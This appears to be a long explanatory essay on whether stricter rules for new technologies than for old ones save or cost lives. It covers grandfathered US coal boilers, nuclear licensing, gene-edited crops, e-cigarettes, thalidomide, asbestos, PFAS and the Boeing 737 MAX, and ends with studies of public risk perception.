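Power stations last far longer than cars, and most of the research concerns coal plants under the US Clean Air Act. The 1970 Act limited sulfur dioxide from large new boilers, but owners could meet the limit by burning low-sulfur coal. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a large source of pollution or substantially modifying an existing one. New coal boilers at large power stations had to remove up to 90 percent of their sulfur dioxide, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to strip the gas from the exhaust. Existing boilers were exempt, though many faced looser state limits.

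Installing a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, according to official estimates cited in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, a working paper on the exemption (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. Congress had expected the old plants to close after about 30 years, but more than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still in use in 2018.

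The exempt plants' long lives don't prove that the exemption kept them open, because Congress may have underestimated how long a boiler can last. Court documents about the utility Duke Energy are stronger evidence. By the late 1980s, some of its exempt plants had deteriorated so far that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned boiler parts at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit, although inflation makes the difference look larger than it was.

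Earlier statistical studies disagreed about the effects of exempting old plants. In Stavins's review, a 1988 study of power plants found that regulation had delayed retirements and thereby harmed the environment. Another, from 1993, estimated that regulation had raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. A study of organic chemical plants found that exempt plants survived longer, while Bialek and colleagues cite a study of printing and paint factories that found no significant effect on the factories' age.

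### What the exemption did to coal boilers

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the working paper, is the most thorough study. It found that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a 60 percent reduction. Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 hours (48 days) more a year. The extra sulfur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

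The working paper had estimated far more damage, $65 billion for 1998, even though its estimates of the other effects were smaller, at 1.5 percentage points and about 800 hours. The damage figure must therefore have fallen because of another part of the calculation, such as the years covered or the value placed on each ton. The working paper had valued every ton at the damage done by one additional ton, which Bialek and colleagues warned would tend to overstate the total.

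The working paper uses records from 1985 to 2017 on 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants. During that period, 542 of the boilers retired. The paper compares exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review, adjusting for age, size, market conditions and other pollution rules, including state limits that the researchers reconstructed from old administrative codes. It classes each boiler by its original status, even if the boiler later lost its exemption, because the owners who gave up an exemption in order to upgrade were probably those with the most to gain from upgrading.

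Exempt boilers are also older and smaller, which is the main difficulty in measuring the exemption's effect. In the raw data they ran less than other boilers and were more likely to have retired, so the result depends on separating the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. This is somewhat easier because the law covered large utility boilers from 1978 but industrial ones only from the 1980s, so some boilers were exempt while others of similar age were not. When Bialek and colleagues looked only at boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. They also argued that any remaining bias probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, since newer boilers are more efficient and ought to run more and last longer.

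The exemption had less effect in states with their own strict limits. Its effect on running hours was no longer statistically significant after about 2010, when natural gas became cheap and regulators announced new rules for coal plants.

The damage figure in the working paper by Bialek and colleagues compares actual emissions with those in a hypothetical world where every boiler had to meet the new-source rules from 1977, so it doesn't measure the harm done by New Source Review. The gap includes the pollution from old boilers' longer lives and longer hours, but also the extra pollution that an exempt boiler emits in each hour it runs, which would exist even if the exemption had changed no owner's decisions. In the invented plant example, they compared 138 or 210 units with 30, and didn't test whether the total was above 180. The paper gives strong evidence that the exemption was harmful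 and prolonged the use of old boilers, but it doesn't establish that the air was dirtier than it would have been without New Source Review.

### Losing the exemption by upgrading

Congress tried to stop owners from extending the lives of old plants indefinitely. A plant lost its exemption if a major modification increased its emissions, but routine maintenance didn't count. The boundary between the two was vague, and the rule gave owners a reason to avoid useful improvements. In 2000, for example, the utility Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would have saved fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level.

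The threat became serious in the late 1990s. In 1998 the EPA demanded records of past work from several utilities, and in November 1999 the Justice Department sued seven companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over projects going back as much as 20 years. An industry council called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units".

*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), an early draft, tested that complaint by comparing two groups of coal plants between 1998 and 2002. Plants that already had scrubbers had little to lose if the EPA treated them as new, so they served as a control group for plants without scrubbers. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), reports that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment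 at the plants without scrubbers but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The draft also found no loss of fuel efficiency. The industry was therefore right that enforcement discouraged investment, but the decline in performance it predicted didn't appear, though five years may have been too short to detect one.

This doesn't contradict the boiler study, because Bushnell and Wolfram measured what happened when the EPA threatened to remove the exemption. Their draft offered only suggestive evidence on the exemption itself. Plants in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar plants elsewhere. That seems to contradict the theory, since a replacement in such a county needed more expensive controls. But these plants were less likely to retire if most other counties in the state also failed the standard, leaving their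 owners few cheaper places nearby to build.

The draft also explains why the replacement model fits American utilities imperfectly. For most of the twentieth century, regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investment. A utility that could immediately recover the full cost of a scrubber would have had no reason to delay building a new plant. But prices adjusted late, and utilities complained that the permitted returns were too low, so some incentive to delay remained.

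The scope of the exemption is still in dispute. In 2003 the EPA tried to exempt replacement work costing up to 20 percent of a plant's capital cost in a year, but a court blocked the rule before it took effect. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's current method of deciding whether changes to a large source trigger a review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*. Guillén (2026) reported in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* that the court left room for lawsuits over individual cases.

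The government has also tried to reduce the burden on new sources. In May 2026, the EPA proposed changing what counts as beginning construction so that, before they have a permit, companies could start building the parts of a site that emit nothing (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*, 2026). The EPA said this would help companies build power stations and data centres for AI.

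### When is an exemption justified?

High retrofit costs can justify exempting a plant that will soon close. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) objected to exemptions without significant limits because they thought such exemptions created bad incentives and could not be defended as fair. They criticised the Bush administration's decision, from 2002, to let exempt plants modernise more freely. They accepted that this would allow some worthwhile upgrades, but argued that it would discourage others.

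Richard Revesz, who also worked on the boiler study, developed the argument with Jack Lienke in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. They answered the claim that owners relied on the law as it stood when they built by arguing that laws often change in foreseeable ways, and that society doesn't protect investors from falling demand or new technology either. They accepted that Congress should not have applied the new-plant standards to old plants immediately, but argued that the case for an exemption weakens with time, as old equipment deteriorates and pollution controls become cheaper.

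They proposed two kinds of time limit. One was like that in the Clean Water Act of 1972, which gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lenient standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Alternatively, Congress could have exempted each power plant until it was thirty years old, the end of its expected life. In the invented example, an exemption that ended in year 10, when the owner would have replaced the plant anyway, would bring total emissions down to 120 units without any retrofit. The date is difficult to choose, because an exemption that ends too early forces the owner to pay for a retrofit or close a useful plant, while one that ends too late still gives the owner a reason to delay replacing it.

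Stavins preferred a cap on total emissions, with permits that companies can trade. Owners then need a permit for every ton they emit, whether it comes from an old plant or a new one. Congress introduced such a system for sulfur dioxide in 1990, but new boilers still had to satisfy New Source Review, so old ones kept part of their advantage.

### When stricter rules for new sources backfire

Exempting old sources can raise total pollution above what it would have been with no rule only if the new source is cleaner than the old one even without the controls. If the uncontrolled new plant in the example also emitted 10 units a year, delaying it would add no pollution, and the rule could only reduce the total. This may be why the 1993 study found that regulation made power plants older but mostly not dirtier. Stavins noted that the fuel efficiency of coal plants had stopped improving in the 1970s,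 so the older plants may have polluted no more than newer ones.

For the exemption to increase total harm, the new source must also replace the old one. When demand for electricity is growing, a utility may build a new plant and keep the old one running. In that case, a rule that prevents the new plant or makes it cleaner reduces pollution. The replacement may also be a different technology that the rule hardly affects. From 1998, almost all new fossil-fuel plants in the United States burned natural gas, and the controls they needed cost much less than those for coal. The scrubber requirement therefore did little to deter utilities from replacing an old coal plant with a gas plant, the most likely replacement.

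Finally, old sources must be replaced slowly enough that the early harm outweighs the later gain over the period that matters. In Gruenspecht's analysis of cars, the early increase in pollution lasted about six years. It can last decades for power stations and buildings, which wear out and become obsolete slowly. Stavins noted in 2005 that the average life of cars had nearly doubled in 25 years, so a stricter standard for new cars would take longer to produce a net benefit than the 1981 standard.

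## How have stricter standards shaped the approval of past technologies?

An old boiler and a new one do the same job in much the same way, so economists can compare them statistically. When the new product is a different kind of technology, they rarely have a control group, and it is harder to know what would have happened under a different rule. Critics of strict entry rules cite nuclear power, gene-edited crops and electronic cigarettes, while defenders cite thalidomide, asbestos, PFAS (long-lasting synthetic chemicals) and the Boeing 737 MAX.

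### Nuclear power and coal

American law limits some pollutants from coal plants, with looser limits for exempt boilers, but it has never capped the number of deaths a plant may cause. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is a year's electricity for roughly 95,000 American homes. The coal figure comes from a 2007 paper and probably overstates the deaths from a plant with modern filters. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, though estimates of Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths vary widely. If nuclear power's true rate were ten times this estimate, coal's would still be about 80 times as high.

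In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, adopted two numerical safety goals for people living near a plant. Their risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents, and their risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying from cancer due to all other causes. Americans then had a yearly chance of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer, so the goals came to yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The goals were not binding, but the NRC notes that they influenced its guidelines for when to require improvements at existing reactors.

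The goals compare a reactor's risk with other risks in life, but not with the risk of the coal plant it might replace. Suppose 100,000 people live near a reactor that generates 8 terawatt-hours a year. The cancer goal allows 0.2 deaths a year among them. At coal power's average death rate, a coal plant with the same output would cause about 200 deaths a year, though over a much wider area.

American utilities cancelled more than 100 of the reactors they had ordered, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and coal-fired generation more than doubled between 1973 and 2007. Stricter safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and some projects were badly managed. Nobody can say with confidence how many more reactors utilities would have built under looser rules.

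The evidence from Germany is better. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government immediately closed almost half of the country's reactors and planned to close the rest by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal plants and imported electricity mostly replaced the lost output. It estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

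However, those reactors had already passed their reviews and run for decades. The study measures what Germany lost by closing working reactors, not what is lost by reviewing new ones strictly. Nuclear power's low death rate also doesn't prove that looser approval rules would have been harmless, because companies built most of the reactors counted in that rate under strict rules.

The United States is now loosening its nuclear rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and reconsider its radiation limits. The NRC has since proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October 2026 it finished a rule that lets applicants rely on data from test reactors run under the Energy or War Department. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the test reactor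 that could affect safety (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*). In November the agency narrowed the work of its independent expert committee to novel designs and issues that matter for safety (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*).

The NRC has also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The requirement rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. If so, reducing a dose always has some benefit, even when it is already within the legal limit. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explained that researchers struggle to tell cancers caused by low doses of radiation from others. The maximum doses would stay the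 same, but people near a plant could receive more radiation than they do now. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the NRC's chairman called the change a removal of "ambiguity". The October and November rules change how the NRC reviews a design, and neither requires it to count the deaths that a reactor would prevent by replacing coal.

### Gene-edited crops and random mutagenesis

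Since the 1930s, plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and kept the plants with useful traits. This has produced at least 3,640 varieties, according to *Beautiful and delicious mutants* (2025), a review of plant breeding. Breeders rarely describe the exact DNA changes, and they don't have to before releasing a variety. *Proposed U.S. regulation of gene-edited food animals is not fit for purpose* (2019) found no documented case of a mutant variety leaving the market because of unexpected harm. This is reassuring, but nobody has to track these varieties, so a small or slow harm could go unnoticed.

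Under the EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms, a developer must obtain authorisation after a risk assessment, and then label, trace and monitor the product. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups went to court over whether these duties covered newer ways of causing mutations, such as gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place. They argued that crops bred to resist herbicides could harm health and the environment whether or not they contained foreign genes.

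The EU's highest court ruled on the case, C-528/16, in July 2018. Its press release, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018), explains that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are legally GMOs, but that the directive exempts techniques with a "long safety record". Techniques that appeared after 2001 had no such record, so the full rules applied to them. The Court thought their risks might resemble those of inserting a foreign gene, because direct changes to DNA could achieve the same effects and developers could produce new varieties far faster than by the older methods.

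Both reasons have some force, but neither takes the size of the edit into account. A plant with a single altered DNA letter had to meet the same requirements as one with a gene from another species, even though a breeder might have obtained the same alteration with radiation. The older methods are also less settled than their exemption implies. *Advancements in genomic crop techniques and considerations for regulation and food safety* (2025) describes newer forms of random mutagenesis that use ion beams or expose seeds to conditions in space. These produce the same kinds of mutations as the earlier forms, but the number and distribution can differ.

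In June 2026 the EU replaced the Court's dividing line with one based largely on the plant's DNA. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) treats an edited plant as equivalent to a conventional one, or "category 1", if the changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. For targeted mutations, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 DNA letters, while a deletion can be any length. A plant may have at most three such changes in each protein-coding sequence and 20 per set of chromosomes. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot qualify. Other edited plants stay under the GMO rules, with some modifications.

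A plant with two sets of chromosomes can therefore have 40 edits. *Fast neutron mutagenesis in soybean enriches for small indels* found an average of 85 mutations in soybean lines treated with radiation, which need no such check. It also found far more natural differences between ordinary soybean lines, so the number of mutations is a poor measure of danger.

The European Commission says the old rules remain in force until the new ones apply on 17 July 2028. England has similar rules (Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026). Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said the European Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

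Nobody has a credible count of lives saved or lost because of the 2018 ruling. Its main harm was delaying crops that might have resisted drought or disease, but breeders don't know which would have succeeded or whether European shoppers would have bought them. The ruling also isn't known to have prevented any illness.

### Cigarettes and e-cigarettes

Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates. Cigarettes that were on sale on February 15, 2007 are exempt from premarket review, and a company can introduce a new cigarette more easily by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one of them, much as a medical device maker can under the 510(k) rule. E-cigarettes had barely reached the United States by that date, so their makers had almost nothing to compare them with.

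E-cigarettes need a full authorisation, for which the FDA must find that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the smokers who would switch or quit against the non-smokers, especially teenagers, who would start using nicotine. The company has to supply the evidence for this comparison.

Companies had applied for about 6.5 million products by a court-ordered deadline in September 2020, and the FDA had authorised 39 by July 2025. The ratio makes the review look more severe than it was, because one company filed for about 4.5 million products, many differing only in flavour, strength or bottle size, and the FDA rejected its application as incomplete. But the agency also denied applications for more than a million flavoured products, usually because the applicant had no trial or long-term study showing that the flavour helped smokers more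 than a tobacco-flavoured product did.

Two companies complained that the FDA had changed its evidence requirements after they applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that argument in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the FDA's failure to consider the companies' plans to keep their products away from teenagers had affected the result. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reported that, in another challenge to the FDA's approach, an appeals court had overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products, ruling that the agency had unlawfully imposed a "de facto ban".

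The FDA has since become more lenient. In May 2026 it authorised four products from Glas, including the first fruit flavours (FDA, 2026). Smokers who tried them were much more likely to give up cigarettes completely, but *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the fruit flavours did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA decided that Glas did not have to show an added benefit for adults, because users must unlock each device, which made teenagers unlikely to use it. That month the agency also published guidelines that could let more unauthorised products stay on sale (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, Associated Press, 2026).

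Whether the strict rule led to more deaths depends on how many e-cigarette users would otherwise have smoked. If vaping does 5 percent of the harm of smoking, e-cigarettes reduce total harm as long as more than 5 in every 100 users would otherwise smoke. If it does 30 percent of the harm, more than 30 in 100 would have to be people who would otherwise smoke. Randomised trials have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do, so at least some vaping replaces smoking. But the share of American high-school students who vaped reached 27.5 percent in 2019, and most of them would probably not have smoked. There are no long-term data on vaping yet. American shops also sold many e-cigarettes without authorisation, so the rule kept fewer products from smokers than regulators rejected.

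### Thalidomide and slow drug approval

In the 1950s doctors commonly prescribed barbiturates for insomnia, and many people died from overdoses. Thalidomide, which went on sale in West Germany in 1957, looked like a much safer sleeping pill because an overdose rarely killed. In September 1960 the American company William S. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell it. Under a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Merrell had to show that thalidomide was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, Merrell could start selling.

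Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer for thalidomide, repeatedly returned Merrell's application as incomplete. She was concerned first about poor data and then about reports of nerve damage in British patients, and she also asked whether the drug might affect a fetus. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to doctors for what it called research.

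Thalidomide is unusually good evidence that strictness prevented harm, because other countries sold the drug in the same years. West Germany had around a million births a year, and about 5,000 babies were affected over roughly four years of sales. The United States had more than four times as many births, so a year of similar use would have harmed about 5,000 children. American doctors might have adopted the drug more slowly, but a total in the thousands is plausible.

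Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. Thalidomide was a weak argument for requiring proof that a drug worked, since it did help people sleep and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 US drug law to about 16 after it. He concluded that the lost benefits far outweighed the savings from keeping ineffective drugs off the market. But the number had begun to fall before the law changed, and it fell in Britain too. Later research by Henry Grabowski and colleagues found a steeper decline in the United States than in Britain, which suggests that the law caused part of it.

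Claims about lives lost to a particular delay can be unreliable. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 Americans a year. Drugs of that type reduce deaths after a heart attack, but practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and the manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The wait for a suitable drug of this type to be approved for heart-attack patients harmed Americans, but they also avoided practolol's side effects.

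In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster, while the legal standard for approval stayed the same. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew, the loss was at most 56,000 years. The estimate of the benefit depends on assumptions about how much patients gained from each drug. Still, the comparison suggests that an agency can save lives by working faster without requiring less evidence.

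### Asbestos and PFAS

Asbestos does not burn, so builders and shipyards used it to protect against fire. Nobody had to test its safety before selling it. A British factory inspector reported lung damage among asbestos workers in 1898. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the workers it examined, and Britain soon introduced dust controls in some factories. But world production kept growing until the late 1970s. The World Health Organization estimates that workplace exposure to asbestos still kills more than 200,000 people a year.

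Testing before sale would probably not have stopped asbestos. The cancers it causes usually take decades to appear, and nobody in the nineteenth century ran the long animal studies that might have revealed them. Governments could have prevented many deaths by acting on the evidence available in 1930. Asbestos was an established industry by then, so its history is also an argument against treating existing hazards leniently.

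Warning signs appeared earlier in the history of PFAS. These chemicals resist heat, water and grease, and many barely break down in nature. 3M began making one of them, PFOA, in 1947, and DuPont used it to make Teflon from 1951. In 1961, DuPont's toxicologists found that it enlarged rats' livers. American law did not require either company to test PFOA before using it, and the 1976 chemicals law let it stay in use because it was already on the market. By the early 2000s, almost every American had PFAS in their blood.

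A legal settlement paid for a study of about 69,000 people who had lived or worked near DuPont's plant in West Virginia. In 2011 and 2012, the three epidemiologists in charge concluded that PFOA probably contributed to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. The EPA estimated in 2024 that limits on PFAS, the group of chemicals that includes PFOA, in drinking water would eventually prevent thousands of deaths.

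Early tests would probably have shown that PFOA stayed in the body and harmed animals, but a regulator might still have approved it if the company had agreed to contain its waste. GenX, the chemical DuPont introduced as a replacement, shows that regulatory review does not always prevent contamination. The EPA reviewed GenX in 2009 and required DuPont to capture nearly all emissions from the new production process. In 2017 North Carolinians learned that GenX was in their drinking water. Much of it was a by-product of an older process at the same site, which the EPA's order did not cover.

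### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate instead of issuing a new one. The changed parts must normally meet current rules, but older rules can continue to apply to parts that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the current rules would be impractical. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. Amending the certificate let Boeing keep a cockpit warning system that did not fully meet a newer standard.

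The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. In the original design, a faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it repeatedly. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch from older 737s without simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months.

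A better review of MCAS could have prevented both crashes, but requiring a new certificate might not have led to a better review. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that all the relevant FAA staff understood the change. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. But the old certificate gave Boeing a commercial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. With a new design, Boeing would have had less to gain from hiding a new system from pilots.

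### When strictness saves lives

Kelsey held up thalidomide for only 14 months before the birth defects became known. The wait was valuable because other countries were already using the drug and discovering what it did. If every country had waited without testing it on pregnant animals, none would have learned about the danger. A delay protects people when someone uses it to gather evidence that could change the decision. By contrast, much of the delay that the FDA eliminated after 1992 was time applications spent waiting for reviewers to read existing evidence.

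Delaying a new product does a lot of harm when the product already in use kills many people and the new one would actually replace it. German coal plants are the clearest example, because the electricity had to come from somewhere. The harm from delaying e-cigarettes is much harder to estimate, because some teenagers who use them would never have smoked. Delaying PFOA would have done little harm, because non-stick pans prevent few deaths.

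Strict standards are most valuable when harm would be widespread before anyone noticed it and would be hard to undo. PFAS, for example, remain in water long after factories stop using them. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days of the second crash only because plane crashes are easy to notice. Cancers that develop slowly from a common product are much harder to notice.

A comparison with the old product can also mislead if it covers only known harms. Thalidomide was attractive because it was safer than barbiturates in an overdose, and a regulator who wanted only a safer sleeping pill could have approved it for that reason. The danger came from an effect that barbiturates did not have, so a comparative standard also needs tests for new kinds of harm.

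## Do people demand more safety from new technologies and from machines?

Huber thought legislators were harder on new hazards partly because voters don't miss products they have never used. This theory about politics doesn't settle whether people themselves would demand more safety from a new technology than from an old one. Some researchers look at the risks people already take to infer what they accept, while others ask them directly.

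### Inferring acceptable risk from existing risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, used accident records and economic data to estimate how much risk people accept for a given benefit. His approach, known as the revealed-preference method, assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial, error and correction, and that this balance would last long enough to guide later decisions. The method implies that a new technology is safe enough if it is no more dangerous than existing ones with similar benefits, so it does not have to meet a stricter standard because it is new.

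Starr concluded that, for the same benefit, the public would accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. He also thought the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times as much risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed the same data and could not reproduce these results. Starr had fitted the curve for involuntary risks to four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the best fit had risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks. If those powers were right, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk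 could not be fixed, because it would shrink about 18-fold every time the benefit doubled.

Starr's inputs were just as unreliable. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably affect what people accept, but they called any numerical ratio speculative. They also noted that Starr had put little weight on the exact figures, though other writers had begun to treat them almost as laws of behaviour.

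### Asking people

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried the other method, expressed preference. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some participants rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated each risk on nine scales, including how voluntary, new, controllable and dreaded it was.

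In half of all their judgments, participants said the activity should be safer. In 40 percent they said the risk was acceptable, and in 10 percent they said it could be higher. They would accept somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, which fits Starr's general idea.

Newness mattered less than the study's reputation suggests. Its correlation with perceived risk was only 0.05, compared with 0.08 for voluntariness and 0.64 for dread (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the nine ratings tended to be correlated with one another, and the researchers could summarise them with two factors. One reflected how severe and dreaded a hazard was, and the other how new, poorly understood and involuntary it was. These factors, together with perceived benefit, helped to predict how much risk people would accept.

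In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a later review of such research, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that dread was the more important factor. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risk reduced and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk mostly followed the expected number of deaths a year.

### The replication

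Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same 30 items. They recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's online labour market in August 2013 and dropped eight who had not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 had first judged risks and 42 had first judged benefits, so the last column below has two figures. A figure below 1 means participants thought the risk could be higher.

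| Item | Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | New (1) to old (7) | Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | Times safer it should be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 7.9 and 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 and 2.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Skiing | 1.6 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 12.1 and 7.1 |
| Food preservatives | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.1 and 1.4 |
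| Handguns | 2.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

These answers don't fit a simple rule that people demand more safety from whatever is new or involuntary. Participants rated nuclear power the newest item on the list, but they wanted a bigger safety improvement in cars. They wanted skiing to become much safer and were nearly content with food preservatives, although by Starr's rule we would expect them to tolerate more risk from skiing.

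However, the figures describe changes from the present risk as participants perceived it. They rated nuclear power's risk of death at 64 and motor vehicles' at 50, although cars kill far more Americans. A person who overestimates a risk and asks for a modest reduction may still be demanding a very low level of actual harm.

In the statistical analysis, each one-point move towards "new" added 14.4 points to perceived risk when the other eight ratings were held constant. But participants nearly always thought that newer hazards were less well understood by the people exposed to them, and each one-point move towards poorer understanding subtracted 17.3 points. For a technology that is both new and poorly understood, the two effects roughly cancel. Neither number is very reliable, because the analysis used nine overlapping ratings and only 30 items.

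The list also contained nothing really new. Fischhoff and colleagues had drawn it up in the 1970s, and by 2013 even nuclear power scored near the middle of the scale. The replication therefore provides little evidence of how people react to a technology in its first years of use.

People may accept more risk from a technology as it becomes familiar. Participants in 2013 judged 66 percent of the risks acceptable, up from 40 percent in 1978, and wanted 26 percent reduced. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggested that the items had become more familiar and many had become safer. The two samples also differed, so the study can't show how much of the change came from familiarity.

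### Are existing risks accepted?

Starr's method assumes that people have accepted the risks they live with. According to Slovic and colleagues, surveys consistently found that people thought the current risks of most activities were too high. This suggests they were dissatisfied with the balance that markets and regulators had struck.

People may also run a risk without knowing how large it is, or because the alternatives are worse. Otway and Cohen pointed out that accident records show the actual risk, whereas people decide based on the risk they perceive. Starr had noted that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen replied that real incomes grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could afford to.

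But people who ask for more safety in a questionnaire don't have to give anything up to get it. Fox-Glassman and Weber only told their participants that safety involves trade-offs, for example that lower speed limits make cars safer but slower. The participants also gave handguns the highest risk rating of all 30 items and then, on average, called that risk acceptable. They may have meant that gun owners choose the risk, or that no law would reduce it.

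People who don't accept the present level of harm will be disappointed by a new technology that merely matches it, even if they have no prejudice against new things. To test whether people hold the new technology to a stricter standard, a researcher has to ask how much harm they would accept from both the old technology and the new one, as studies of self-driving cars have done.

### Four to five times as safe

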